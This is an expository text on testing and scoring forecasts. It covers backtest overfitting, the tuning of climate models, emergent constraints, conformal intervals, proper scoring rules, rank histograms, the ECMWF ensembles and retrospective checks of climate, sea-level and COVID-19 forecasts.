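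Here E[max_N] is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 45 strategies it is about 2.24, and dividing by √5 gives a ratio of 1.0 over five years, which many investors would find attractive. With two years of data, seven strategies are enough to produce nearly the same ratio. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise trying no more than 45 variations on five years of daily data and no more than seven on two years.

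An overfitted strategy may do worse than one chosen at random. If prices tend to fall back after an unusual rise, a strategy fitted to the rise will lose money when they fall.

An analyst who holds back part of the record can still overfit by trying variations until one also does well on that part, much as the hydrologists did in the example from Oreskes and colleagues. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), Bailey and colleagues propose a test of the selection process. The analyst cuts the record into, say, 16 slices and goes through all 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. Each time, the analyst picks the variation that does best on the chosen eight and finds its rank on the other eight. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the picked variation ranks below the median on the other eight. The method requires the results of every variation tried,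 including those the analyst discarded.

### If a modeller tunes a model to the past, does the match count?

Climate modellers face a similar problem because they already know how much the world has warmed. *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives an unusually frank account of one case. In 2013, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model and found that the model's climate sensitivity had roughly doubled, to about 7 °C. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world over the twentieth century.

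The team decided to tune the model to match past warming by lowering its sensitivity to about 3 °C. Measuring sensitivity in the full model would have taken weeks or months each time, so they ran the atmosphere alone overnight, with the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere, and estimated the sensitivity from the change in radiation. The most effective adjustment was to increase the mixing between shallow clouds and the air around them. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C, and the average of 100 simulations followed the observed warming very closely.

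Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test. A model with high climate sensitivity could also produce the right total warming if it had strong cooling from aerosols, the small particles in polluted air. When they gave a much simpler model a sensitivity of 7 °C and extra aerosol cooling, it reached about the right overall warming but was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The timing of the warming therefore provided information beyond the total.

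Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35% said that twentieth-century warming was an important target during model development, and 30% said they would not consider it at all.

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also support it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject this rule. In Bayesian reasoning, the same data can determine a model's parameters and also favour that model over a rival. They compare two simple models:

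linear: y = αt + β + noise

quadratic: y = αt² + β + noise

In both the linear and the quadratic model, α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 versions of each model. The probability of the data under a model is a weighted average of their probabilities under its versions, as in Bayesian model averaging. Suppose the readings at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and all versions of a model are equally plausible beforehand. The readings are then almost ten times as probable under the linear model as under the quadratic. If the linear model is right, there is a 95% probability, given the readings, that α is 1 or 2. The forecaster has used each reading both to compare the models and to estimate α, without counting it twice.

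Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in climate research. One study compared models driven by human influences alone with models that also included natural ones, such as changes in the sun. It used past temperatures both to estimate the strength of aerosol cooling and to compare the two sets of models. The best-fitting versions all included both kinds of influence.

The philosopher John Worrall has objected that data used to construct a specific version of a theory support that version but not the general theory behind it. Under the averaging step, however, a general model does gain support if its versions fit the data better on average than those of its rival. Averaging also limits how much support a model gains from being tuned to match the data. Suppose modellers could tune one model to give any past warming between 0 and 2 °C, and another only to values between 0.8 and 1.2 °C, with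 all values in each range equally plausible. Both can match an observed warming of 1 °C perfectly, but the observation favours the less flexible model by five to one.

Steele and Werndl warn that if modellers already consider a model plausible because it matches past warming, they cannot raise their confidence again by pointing to the match. They also accept that past data may be a poor guide to a model's future accuracy. Their later article *Model-Selection Theory* calls the rule against double-counting too crude, while *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) argues that cross-validation supports part of the intuition behind the rule.

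They have the better argument when the task is to compare models. Unused data are still necessary for estimating how large a model's errors will be. If a linear regression with four parameters has the right equation and is fitted to ten observations, its expected average squared error is 0.6 times the noise variance on those observations and 1.4 times the noise variance on ten new ones taken under the same conditions. The Max Planck model's close match similarly overstates its accuracy. The match is also weak evidence for the model's equations, since the team had shown that those equations could give a sensitivity from under 3 to about 7 °C.

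### Emergent constraints on a new set of models

Climate scientists also use observations to choose among the projections of many models. An emergent constraint is a relation across a set of models between something measurable today and future warming. Researchers plot the measurable quantity against climate sensitivity, with one point for each model, and fit a line. Their estimate for the real world is the sensitivity on that line at the observed value.

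Researchers have many quantities to try and only a few dozen models, so they may find correlations that arise by chance. If they tried 100 quantities unrelated to sensitivity, about five would show a correlation that passes the usual 5% significance test. A good constraint should therefore have a physical explanation and hold in models that its discoverers did not use.

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, ran this test on 11 published constraints. Ten came mostly from CMIP5 models and one from CMIP3, and none used CMIP6. Eight of the 11 relations passed the 5% test in CMIP5, but only five did in CMIP6, where the 66% ranges for climate sensitivity were on average 51% wider. The table gives four of the results. R² is the share of the variance in climate sensitivity across models that the fitted line explains.

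| Quantity measured today | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | 66% range, CMIP5 (°C) | 66% range, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Rainfall error in the south-eastern Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
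| Seasonal response of low marine clouds to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

Five passes out of 11 is still far more than chance would produce, although the significance tests are too lenient because some models are related. The cloud-cover relation has the best record, having come from CMIP3 and passed in both later sets. The last row shows how much a result can depend on the choice of models. R² was 0.38 with the CMIP5 models from the original study that were still available. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models reduced it to 0.05, yet in CMIP6 this relation was stronger than any of the others.

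Some of the failed relations may have been coincidences, and others may have depended on features of the older models. In CMIP5, the models disagreed about warming mainly because of clouds over subtropical oceans, whereas clouds over the Southern Ocean explain much of the high sensitivity of some CMIP6 models. A measurement that tracks subtropical clouds would then lose much of its value. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) re-examines why the relation with temperature variability works in CMIP5 but not in CMIP6.

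An earlier test had a similar result. According to Schlund and colleagues, Peter Caldwell and his co-authors tested five constraints from older sets of models on CMIP5 in 2018, and only one passed.

These tests use new groups rather than future observations, so a relation that holds in every new set of models could still fail in the real climate if all the models omit the same process.

### Intervals from held-out errors

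A forecaster can also use errors on held-out data to set the width of a forecast interval, using conformal inference. Suppose the forecaster fits a model to the early part of a record and uses it to forecast 19 later values, then ranks the errors by size and takes the 18th smallest. The interval for the next value is the new forecast plus or minus that error.

This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among itself and the 19 old errors. In 18 cases out of 20, it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error. This holds even if the model is wrong, though a bad model gives a wide interval.

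Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, apply the method to maps of temperature and rainfall. They combine the climate models into one forecast, by plain averaging or machine learning, and compare it with observations from a held-out calibration period. They then rank the error maps by how typical they are and add each of the most typical 90% to a future forecast. The results form a conformal ensemble, whose spread comes from past forecast errors instead of disagreement among the models. With 200 months of calibration data, the method should in theory capture between 90% and 90.5% of outcomes.

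A changing climate breaks exchangeability, because errors made in a warmer world may differ from earlier ones. If errors are normally distributed and the forecast later develops a bias of one standard deviation, a 90% interval will contain only 74% of outcomes, and a bias of two standard deviations reduces that to 36%.

Harris and Sriver measured the effect by treating each climate model in turn as the real world. They fitted their method to that model's simulated climate up to mid-2007, calibrated it on the period to March 2024 and tested it on the rest of the century. On artificial data with no trend, coverage was between 89% and 91%. On the climate simulations it ranged from 83% to 98%, depending on the variable and on how they combined the models and ranked the error maps. Ranking maps by their largest error at any location worked worst, and its coverage for temperature fell sharply after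 2070.

A longer calibration period was not always better, because old errors can be irrelevant to the future climate. The errors in neighbouring months are also correlated, so 200 months may contain far fewer than 200 independent errors.

Harris and Sriver's 90% band for global average temperature up to 2100 is much narrower than the spread of the CMIP6 models. Its width comes from forecast errors between 2005 and 2024. Harris and Sriver acknowledge that their method does not model uncertainty about the physics and that its intervals could be poorly calibrated in the future. Their test with simulated worlds and the similar test of ClimWIP's weights cannot detect errors that all the climate models share.

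## Scoring a probabilistic forecast and knowing when the score means little

A test on unseen data compares forecasts with outcomes. If a forecast predicts a single value, its error is the distance between that value and the outcome. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain has no such error, because it is compatible with both a wet day and a dry day. Evaluators can judge such forecasts only by looking at many together.

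### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Coverage should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Evaluators usually measure it by the average width of the intervals, which they can calculate without knowing the outcomes.

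Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

They demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Each day has a state, μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives a normal distribution centred on it, with the correct standard deviation. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and gives the same wide distribution every day. A third forecaster knows μ but each day hands the job to one of three students at random. The first student's forecasts are half a unit too high, the second's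 are half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 1.3. The table gives results for 10,000 simulated days.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Three students | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage barely distinguishes the three forecasters, but the last two columns, in which lower is better, put them in the right order.

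### Proper scoring rules

Both columns use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. Some of these rules date from the early 1950s. In the 1970s, researchers developed them into a principled way of assessing forecasts, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

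The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the remaining term is smallest when p equals q. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would encourage exaggeration. With q = 0.7, a forecaster who reported 70% would have an average distance of 0.42, while one who reported 100% would have an average of only 0.30.

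The logarithmic score depends only on the probability, or probability density, f(y), that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, y:

logarithmic score = −ln f(y)

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad score. Such heavy penalties suit people who bet on the probabilities, like the casino owner in the fish pond example. But they also let one surprise outweigh years of ordinary forecasts, and Gneiting and colleagues regard this lack of robustness as a drawback.

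They use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a more robust alternative for quantities such as temperature:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least as large as the outcome y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared difference between the two is the Brier score for the forecast that the value will be z or less. The CRPS adds up these scores over all values of z.

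An equivalent formula is easier to use with an ensemble:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. In the earlier example, the ensemble was 8, 10 and 15 and the outcome was 12. The members miss the outcome by 4, 2 and 3, an average of 3. Two draws can give nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, and the average difference within a pair is 28/9, or about 3.11. Half of this is 1.56, so the CRPS is 3 − 1.56 = 1.44. If the distances are squared, the same formula gives the squared error of the ensemble mean.

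The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome. A forecast of 11, the ensemble's mean, would therefore have scored 1, better than the whole ensemble. But if the outcome had been 16, the single number would have scored 5 and the ensemble 3.44, so one outcome is weak evidence of which forecasting method is better.

Small ensembles also score worse than the distributions they come from. If N members are drawn at random from the correct distribution, their expected CRPS is 1 + 1/N times that of the distribution. The increase is a third for three members but only 2% for fifty, so comparisons between ensembles of different sizes need a correction.

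### Skill against a baseline

A CRPS of 0.56 means little by itself, because some quantities are harder to forecast than others. Forecasters therefore compare the average score with that of a simple baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, or 100%. A score of zero means the forecasts are no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they are worse. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's skill relative to the climatological one is 1 − 0.56/0.78, or 28%. Nobody could do better in the long run, because the rest of the variation is noise.

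An easy baseline makes forecasters look more skilful. Suppose the seasons account for 80% of the variance in a city's daily temperature. A forecast of the usual temperature for the date then has a skill of 80%, measured by squared error, against a baseline that always gives the annual average. The same forecast has zero skill against a baseline that gives the usual temperature for the date. For a quantity that has grown steadily for years, "no change" is also an easy baseline, and a continuation of the trend is a fairer one.

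A good baseline also helps to separate better forecasting from easier weather. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that six-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental service, recently had their smallest errors yet in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, part of the gain probably came from slightly more persistent weather, which also improved a baseline forecast of no change. In the northern hemisphere, the no-change forecast got worse while ECMWF's improved.

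ECMWF also uses a harder baseline, made with ERA5, a system built on an older version of its model that stays the same from year to year. It puts a normal distribution around each ERA5 forecast, based on the errors of the previous 30 days. Weather that is easier to predict helps both sets of forecasts, so an increase in skill relative to ERA5 is more likely to come from changes to the current model.

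### Reading a rank histogram

A rank histogram can often show what is wrong with an ensemble, which a score does not. To build one, forecasters sort the members from lowest to highest and find the outcome's place among them. In the ensemble of 8, 10 and 15, an outcome of 12 takes the third of four possible places. They repeat this for many forecasts and plot how often the outcome took each place.

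If the outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble, every place is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 50 members there are 51 places, so the outcome should fall outside the ensemble 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. A U-shaped histogram means outcomes fall at or beyond the ends too often, usually because the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests it is too wide. A sloped histogram indicates bias. If outcomes pile up in the highest places, the forecasts are too low.

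A flat histogram does not prove calibration. Hamill makes this point in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), and the three students are a version of his example. Their combined histogram is almost flat, although each student is wrong every time. The 90% intervals cover about 86% of outcomes for each of the two students whose forecasts have a biased centre, and 97% for the student whose forecasts are too wide. Pooling the results cancels out these faults. A histogram for each student would expose them, but in practice an evaluator may not know how to divide the forecasts.

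Rank histograms of other shapes can mislead too. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread, but its forecasts are one standard deviation too high in winter and one too low in summer. Its histogram over the year will be U-shaped. Widening the ensemble would flatten the histogram but make the forecasts less sharp. The right remedy is to correct the bias in each season.

Errors in the observations also push outcomes towards the ends of the histogram. If the measurement error has half the standard deviation of a perfectly calibrated ensemble, its 90% intervals will contain only 86% of the measurements. Hamill therefore advises evaluators to allow for observation error. He also warns that a significance test of the histogram's shape requires cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

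### Checking weather ensembles every day

Weather forecasters can compare an ensemble's spread with its errors under nearly ideal conditions, because they get new outcomes every day. ECMWF runs a physics-based ensemble with its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which forecasts up to 15 days ahead on a grid of about 9 km. On 1 July 2025, it added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts from a machine-learned model (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS has the same forecast range but uses a coarser grid of about 31 km. According to *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, ECMWF trained the model to minimise a loss based on the CRPS, a proper scoring rule.

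In a well-tuned ensemble, the typical error of the ensemble mean matches the standard deviation of the members, after a correction for the number of members. Haiden and colleagues found that the two matched very well in the IFS ensemble's forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the standard deviation was too small, by more than in previous years.

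An ensemble's spread must match the forecast error on average, but that is not sufficient. Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1 on calm days and 3 on unsettled days, and both are equally common. An ensemble with a constant standard deviation of 2.24 would match the average squared error, and its 90% intervals would contain 89% of outcomes. But they would contain nearly all outcomes on calm days and only 78% on unsettled days, when users most need to know the risk.

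ECMWF checks whether an ensemble's spread indicates the size of its error by sorting forecasts into equal-sized groups by spread and comparing the average error of each group. The spread is only a moderate guide to the size of the error one day ahead, but six days ahead it generally tracks how errors vary between days and places.

Another of ECMWF's headline measures is the share of its ensemble forecasts with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 °C for the temperature 2 m above the ground. That share has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years.

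Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, typically has 5–15% lower errors than the IFS several days ahead, and that its precipitation forecasts are about 10% better. The machine-learned forecasts also place tropical cyclones more accurately, but they tend to make them too weak. Haiden (2026) found that AIFS ENS typically makes 10–20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics five days ahead in winter, though it does not always beat the IFS over Europe.

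An ensemble forecast can score well even when its spread is wrong. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists a spread that is too large for a range of variables, including the temperature 1.5 km up between days two and eight of the forecast. This machine-learned ensemble changes the initial state by the same amount as the IFS ensemble does, and ECMWF is investigating whether to rescale those changes.

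An outside test gave a different result for wind. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed 10 m above the ground at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The IFS forecasts were substantially better at every range from one to 15 days. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisers had noted that the machine-learned forecasts were better for this quantity, especially over Europe, and that the benefits were larger over flat terrain. Kocsis and Baran used stations across the globe and took each forecast from the nearest grid point, which may put the coarser model at a disadvantage in hilly country.

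When Kocsis and Baran used past forecasts and observations to correct both ensembles statistically, the gap shrank greatly and was mostly significant only at short range. Much of the IFS's lead therefore came from systematic errors that a user can remove. Someone who plans to use the raw forecasts at a windy hilltop should give this test more weight than ECMWF's averages.

Even a large forecast record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. The machine-learned forecasts lost a little skill over 12 months, and Haiden and colleagues note that the lead of such forecasts over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on recent data. The first version of AIFS ENS also did worse when it started from data produced by a new version of the IFS, so ECMWF upgraded both systems together on 12 May 2026.

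### How little ten successes prove

Few forecasters outside meteorology have thousands of outcomes to score against. Suppose a forecaster has published ten 90% intervals, and all ten contained the outcome. If the intervals are independent and their true coverage is 90%, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The table gives the probability of each result for three levels of true coverage.

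| Intervals containing the outcome | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% | True coverage 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 7 or fewer | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Ten successes out of ten make 70% coverage implausible, but not 80%. If 70%, 80% and 90% coverage were equally likely beforehand, this record leaves a 22% probability that the true coverage is 80%, meaning that the forecaster's intervals miss twice as often as claimed. A poor record is also inconclusive, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance of missing three or more times out of ten.

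A test needs about 100 independent forecast intervals to have a 5% chance of rejecting a forecaster whose 90% intervals are calibrated and a 90% chance of detecting one whose intervals have only 80% coverage. Collecting that many from one-year forecasts of a single quantity would take a century.

Dependence between the outcomes weakens the evidence further. If the outcomes are independent, ten successes in ten forecasts are about 12 times as probable with 90% coverage as with 70%. If a single shock decides all ten outcomes, so that the intervals succeed or fail together, the ratio is only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Forecasts of ten countries' growth in the same year may be close to this second case.

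Short records are least informative about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a certain disaster is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% every year and another says 0.1%. As long as no disaster happens, the forecaster who says 0.1% has the better score under any proper scoring rule. On the logarithmic score, that forecaster has a 61% chance of still being ahead after 50 years, and a single disaster would erase a lead built up over about 250 quiet years.

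### Comparing two forecasters

When two forecasters have predicted the same outcomes, the one with the better average score may only have been lucky. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, estimates how easily luck could explain the difference. For each outcome t, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's to get a difference, d_t. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

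DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

Here d̄ is the average of the n differences. V is their long-run variance, which allows for correlation between them:

V = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_(h−1))

γ_0 is the ordinary variance of the differences, γ_k is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is how many periods ahead the forecasts extend. A value of DM beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the two forecasters were equally good. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute the test's popularity to its simplicity and to the wide range of scores it can handle.

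As in rolling-origin evaluation, overlapping forecasts make the differences correlated, so the covariances can matter a lot. Suppose two forecasters each make a year-ahead forecast every month for 120 months. Their scores differ by 0.4 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be 0.18 and DM would be 2.2, which is just significant. But if the correlation between differences falls linearly from 1 at a gap of zero to 0 at a gap of 12 months, V is 12 times γ_0. The standard error then rises to 0.63 and DM falls to 0.6, because the 120 forecasts contain only about as much information as ten independent ones.

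The evaluator also has to estimate V, which is hard when h is a large fraction of n. For forecasts 24 months ahead, the formula needs 23 covariances. The ten-year example of rolling-origin evaluation gave 61 forecasts, so the evaluator would have only 38 pairs to estimate the covariance at the longest gap.

The estimates also tend to be too low. Differences from a sample's own average add up to zero, so if the formula included the estimated covariances at every possible gap, they would cancel γ_0 exactly and V would be zero. Stopping at h − 1 leaves out part of that sum, but the estimate still tends to get closer to zero as the forecasts get longer. It can also be negative, in which case the standard error doesn't exist. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently at sample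 sizes common in practice. Some of the remedies they examined use estimators of V that cannot be negative. These always give a usable standard error, but the record still has too few independent outcomes.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold objects that much of the literature uses the test to compare models in backtests, when it is meant for comparing forecasts. To compare models, he recommends simpler methods that use the whole record. Those methods require access to the models, so someone choosing between two institutions that publish only their forecasts has to rely on the scores.

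## What past forecasts of climate, epidemics, economies and storms show about the limits of testing

A score measures how accurate past forecasts were, but users want to know how far to trust the next one. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, economists and weather forecasters have compared published forecasts with what happened. In their records, forecasts were sometimes better or worse than the quality of the model would suggest, and some models failed just when people most needed them.

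### Sound equations, wrong inputs

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures that followed. They searched the literature for early papers that projected future temperatures and stated the carbon dioxide levels they assumed, then added the main projections of the first three IPCC reports. Because these projections were published before the temperatures used to test them were recorded, modellers could not have tuned them to match, as they can with a hindcast.

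Forcing is the combined effect of the factors that drive the climate, measured in watts per square metre. Projected warming depends on how much the forcing changes and how strongly temperature responds. Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected with observed warming without separating these two influences. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

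They then compared the strength of the response:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model run with too much forcing can still pass this comparison if its warming per unit of forcing is right. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, gave about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing had risen 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, such as CFCs. After correcting for this, the model's response to forcing was roughly 21% too strong (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. RealClimate notes that even a model with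 perfect physics would have projected the wrong warming if its developers had assumed, as some did, a carbon dioxide level of 450 parts per million in 2020.

The table gives some of the skill scores, measured against a baseline forecast of no change.

| Projection | Skill for warming | Skill for response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
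| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The correction is fair to the modellers, who could not be expected to foresee emissions. But it doesn't help someone who needed to know in 1988 what the temperature would be in 2017, because the error in the middle scenario was still 54%. Forecasters could also abuse such corrections by blaming the inputs for every failure. Hausfather and colleagues applied theirs to every projection, and it made some look worse, including Mitchell's projection and Hansen's low scenario.

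A forecast of no change is easy to beat when a quantity keeps rising, but in 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Extending that trend would have given a worse forecast than assuming no change. Early climate modellers correctly predicted a reversal, which is much stronger evidence for their physics than correctly predicting a continued trend would have been.

Even so, the 17 projections are far fewer than 17 independent tests, because they all concern the same few decades of one planet's average temperature, and three of them come from Hansen's 1988 paper. "Consistent" is also a lenient standard over short periods. The skill score for the IPCC's 2001 projection has an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.98 for warming and a range that extends below zero for the response to forcing. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* repeats the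 comparison with newer temperature data up to 2020.

### Right totals from wrong parts

Manabe's and Mitchell's 1970 projections were among the most accurate for warming but much less accurate for how strongly temperature responds to a given forcing. In their models, the atmosphere adjusts to a new forcing at once, without the delay while the oceans take up heat, so the response was too strong. The models also left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors largely cancelled.

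If a climate model's response is 25% too strong and its forcing is 20% too weak, the errors cancel and the model forecasts the right amount of warming, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Correcting the forcing alone would make the forecast warming 25% too high, so a modeller who judged each change by its effect on total warming would reject the correction.

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes research that Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their co-authors published in 2025. In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. Satellites, whose measurements were not used in the projection, recorded a rise of 9 cm. However, the projection put the contribution from melting ice sheets more than 2 cm too low. The total was only about 1 cm too low, so the other contributions together must have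 been about 1 cm too high.

Researchers in 1996 knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and ice from Greenland has flowed into the sea faster than they expected. These errors may not keep cancelling out, because the different contributions may grow at different rates. If the underestimate for ice grew with the square of time and the overestimate for other contributions grew in proportion to time, errors of −2 cm and +1 cm after 30 years would become −18 cm and +3 cm after 90 years. The total would be only 1 cm too low after 30 years but 15 cm too low after 90, so checking the total over the first 30 years would not reveal the problem.

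Comparing each part of a projection with observations is a harder test than comparing the total. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) did this region by region for the sea-level projections in the IPCC's fifth assessment report, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*. After filtering out most of the natural variability, they found that projections and observations agreed within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area. Projections of the changes caused by the ocean's density and currents were too high in some regions and too low in others. Projections of the changes caused by added water, such as meltwater, tended to be too high.

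The 1996 projection had too little ice melt, but the next error may not be in the same direction. Neighbouring stretches of ocean rise and fall together, so 96% of the ocean's area is weaker evidence than 96% of a set of independent forecasts. Camargo and colleagues also point out that nobody can yet test the newest projections in this way, because they start around 2020. The accuracy of older projections supports newer ones only to the extent that the models share the same physics.

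### COVID-19 forecasts at the turning points

Short-term epidemic forecasts can be checked within weeks rather than decades. In 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a group of research teams working with the CDC, the US public health agency, began collecting forecasts each week, before the outcomes were known. The Hub combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' forecasts at each level of probability. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead for the nation, its states and its counties.

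The Hub's baseline used the latest week's cases as its central forecast for each of the next four weeks, with a range based on previous week-to-week changes. Only seven of 22 teams beat it for the states, and 11 did for the nation. The ensemble beat it at both scales, and only one team's model did better than the ensemble across the measures. That team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record leaves out the Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub tried weighting the teams by past performance, but this did not improve on the plain median.

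Lopez and colleagues used the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule that approximates the CRPS. It combines the error of the median with a penalty for each interval. For a 95% interval, the penalty is

0.025 × width + distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Suppose a state reported 1,000 cases last week. A team gives a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200, and the baseline gives 300 to 1,700. If cases stay at 1,000, the team's penalty is 10 and the baseline's is 35. If cases jump to 1,500, the team's penalty is 310 and the baseline's is still 35. One such jump cancels the advantage the team gains over 11 weeks of steady cases.

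Similarly, in the real epidemic, the baseline, which always predicted a flat trend, beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. The teams generally predicted too few cases during rises and too many during declines. They forecast an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks.

Coverage dropped sharply at the same times. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes were inside the 95% intervals. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week-ahead state forecasts. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases in most places were outside the 95% interval at all four forecast horizons.

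Averaging over the whole period would have understated the problem, as it would for a weather ensemble whose spread is too narrow only on unsettled days. Evaluators have to assess each phase separately to see the failure, and forecasters do not know at the time which phase they are in.

Combining the teams' forecasts did not solve this problem because the teams missed the same turns. Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Most teams beat the baseline for deaths, and the ensemble's intervals had better coverage. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters can use case counts to anticipate a turn in deaths, but no equally clear signal comes before a turn in cases. A good record for deaths would therefore have been a poor reason to trust the case forecasts, even though the same teams made both, using the same methods in the same epidemic.

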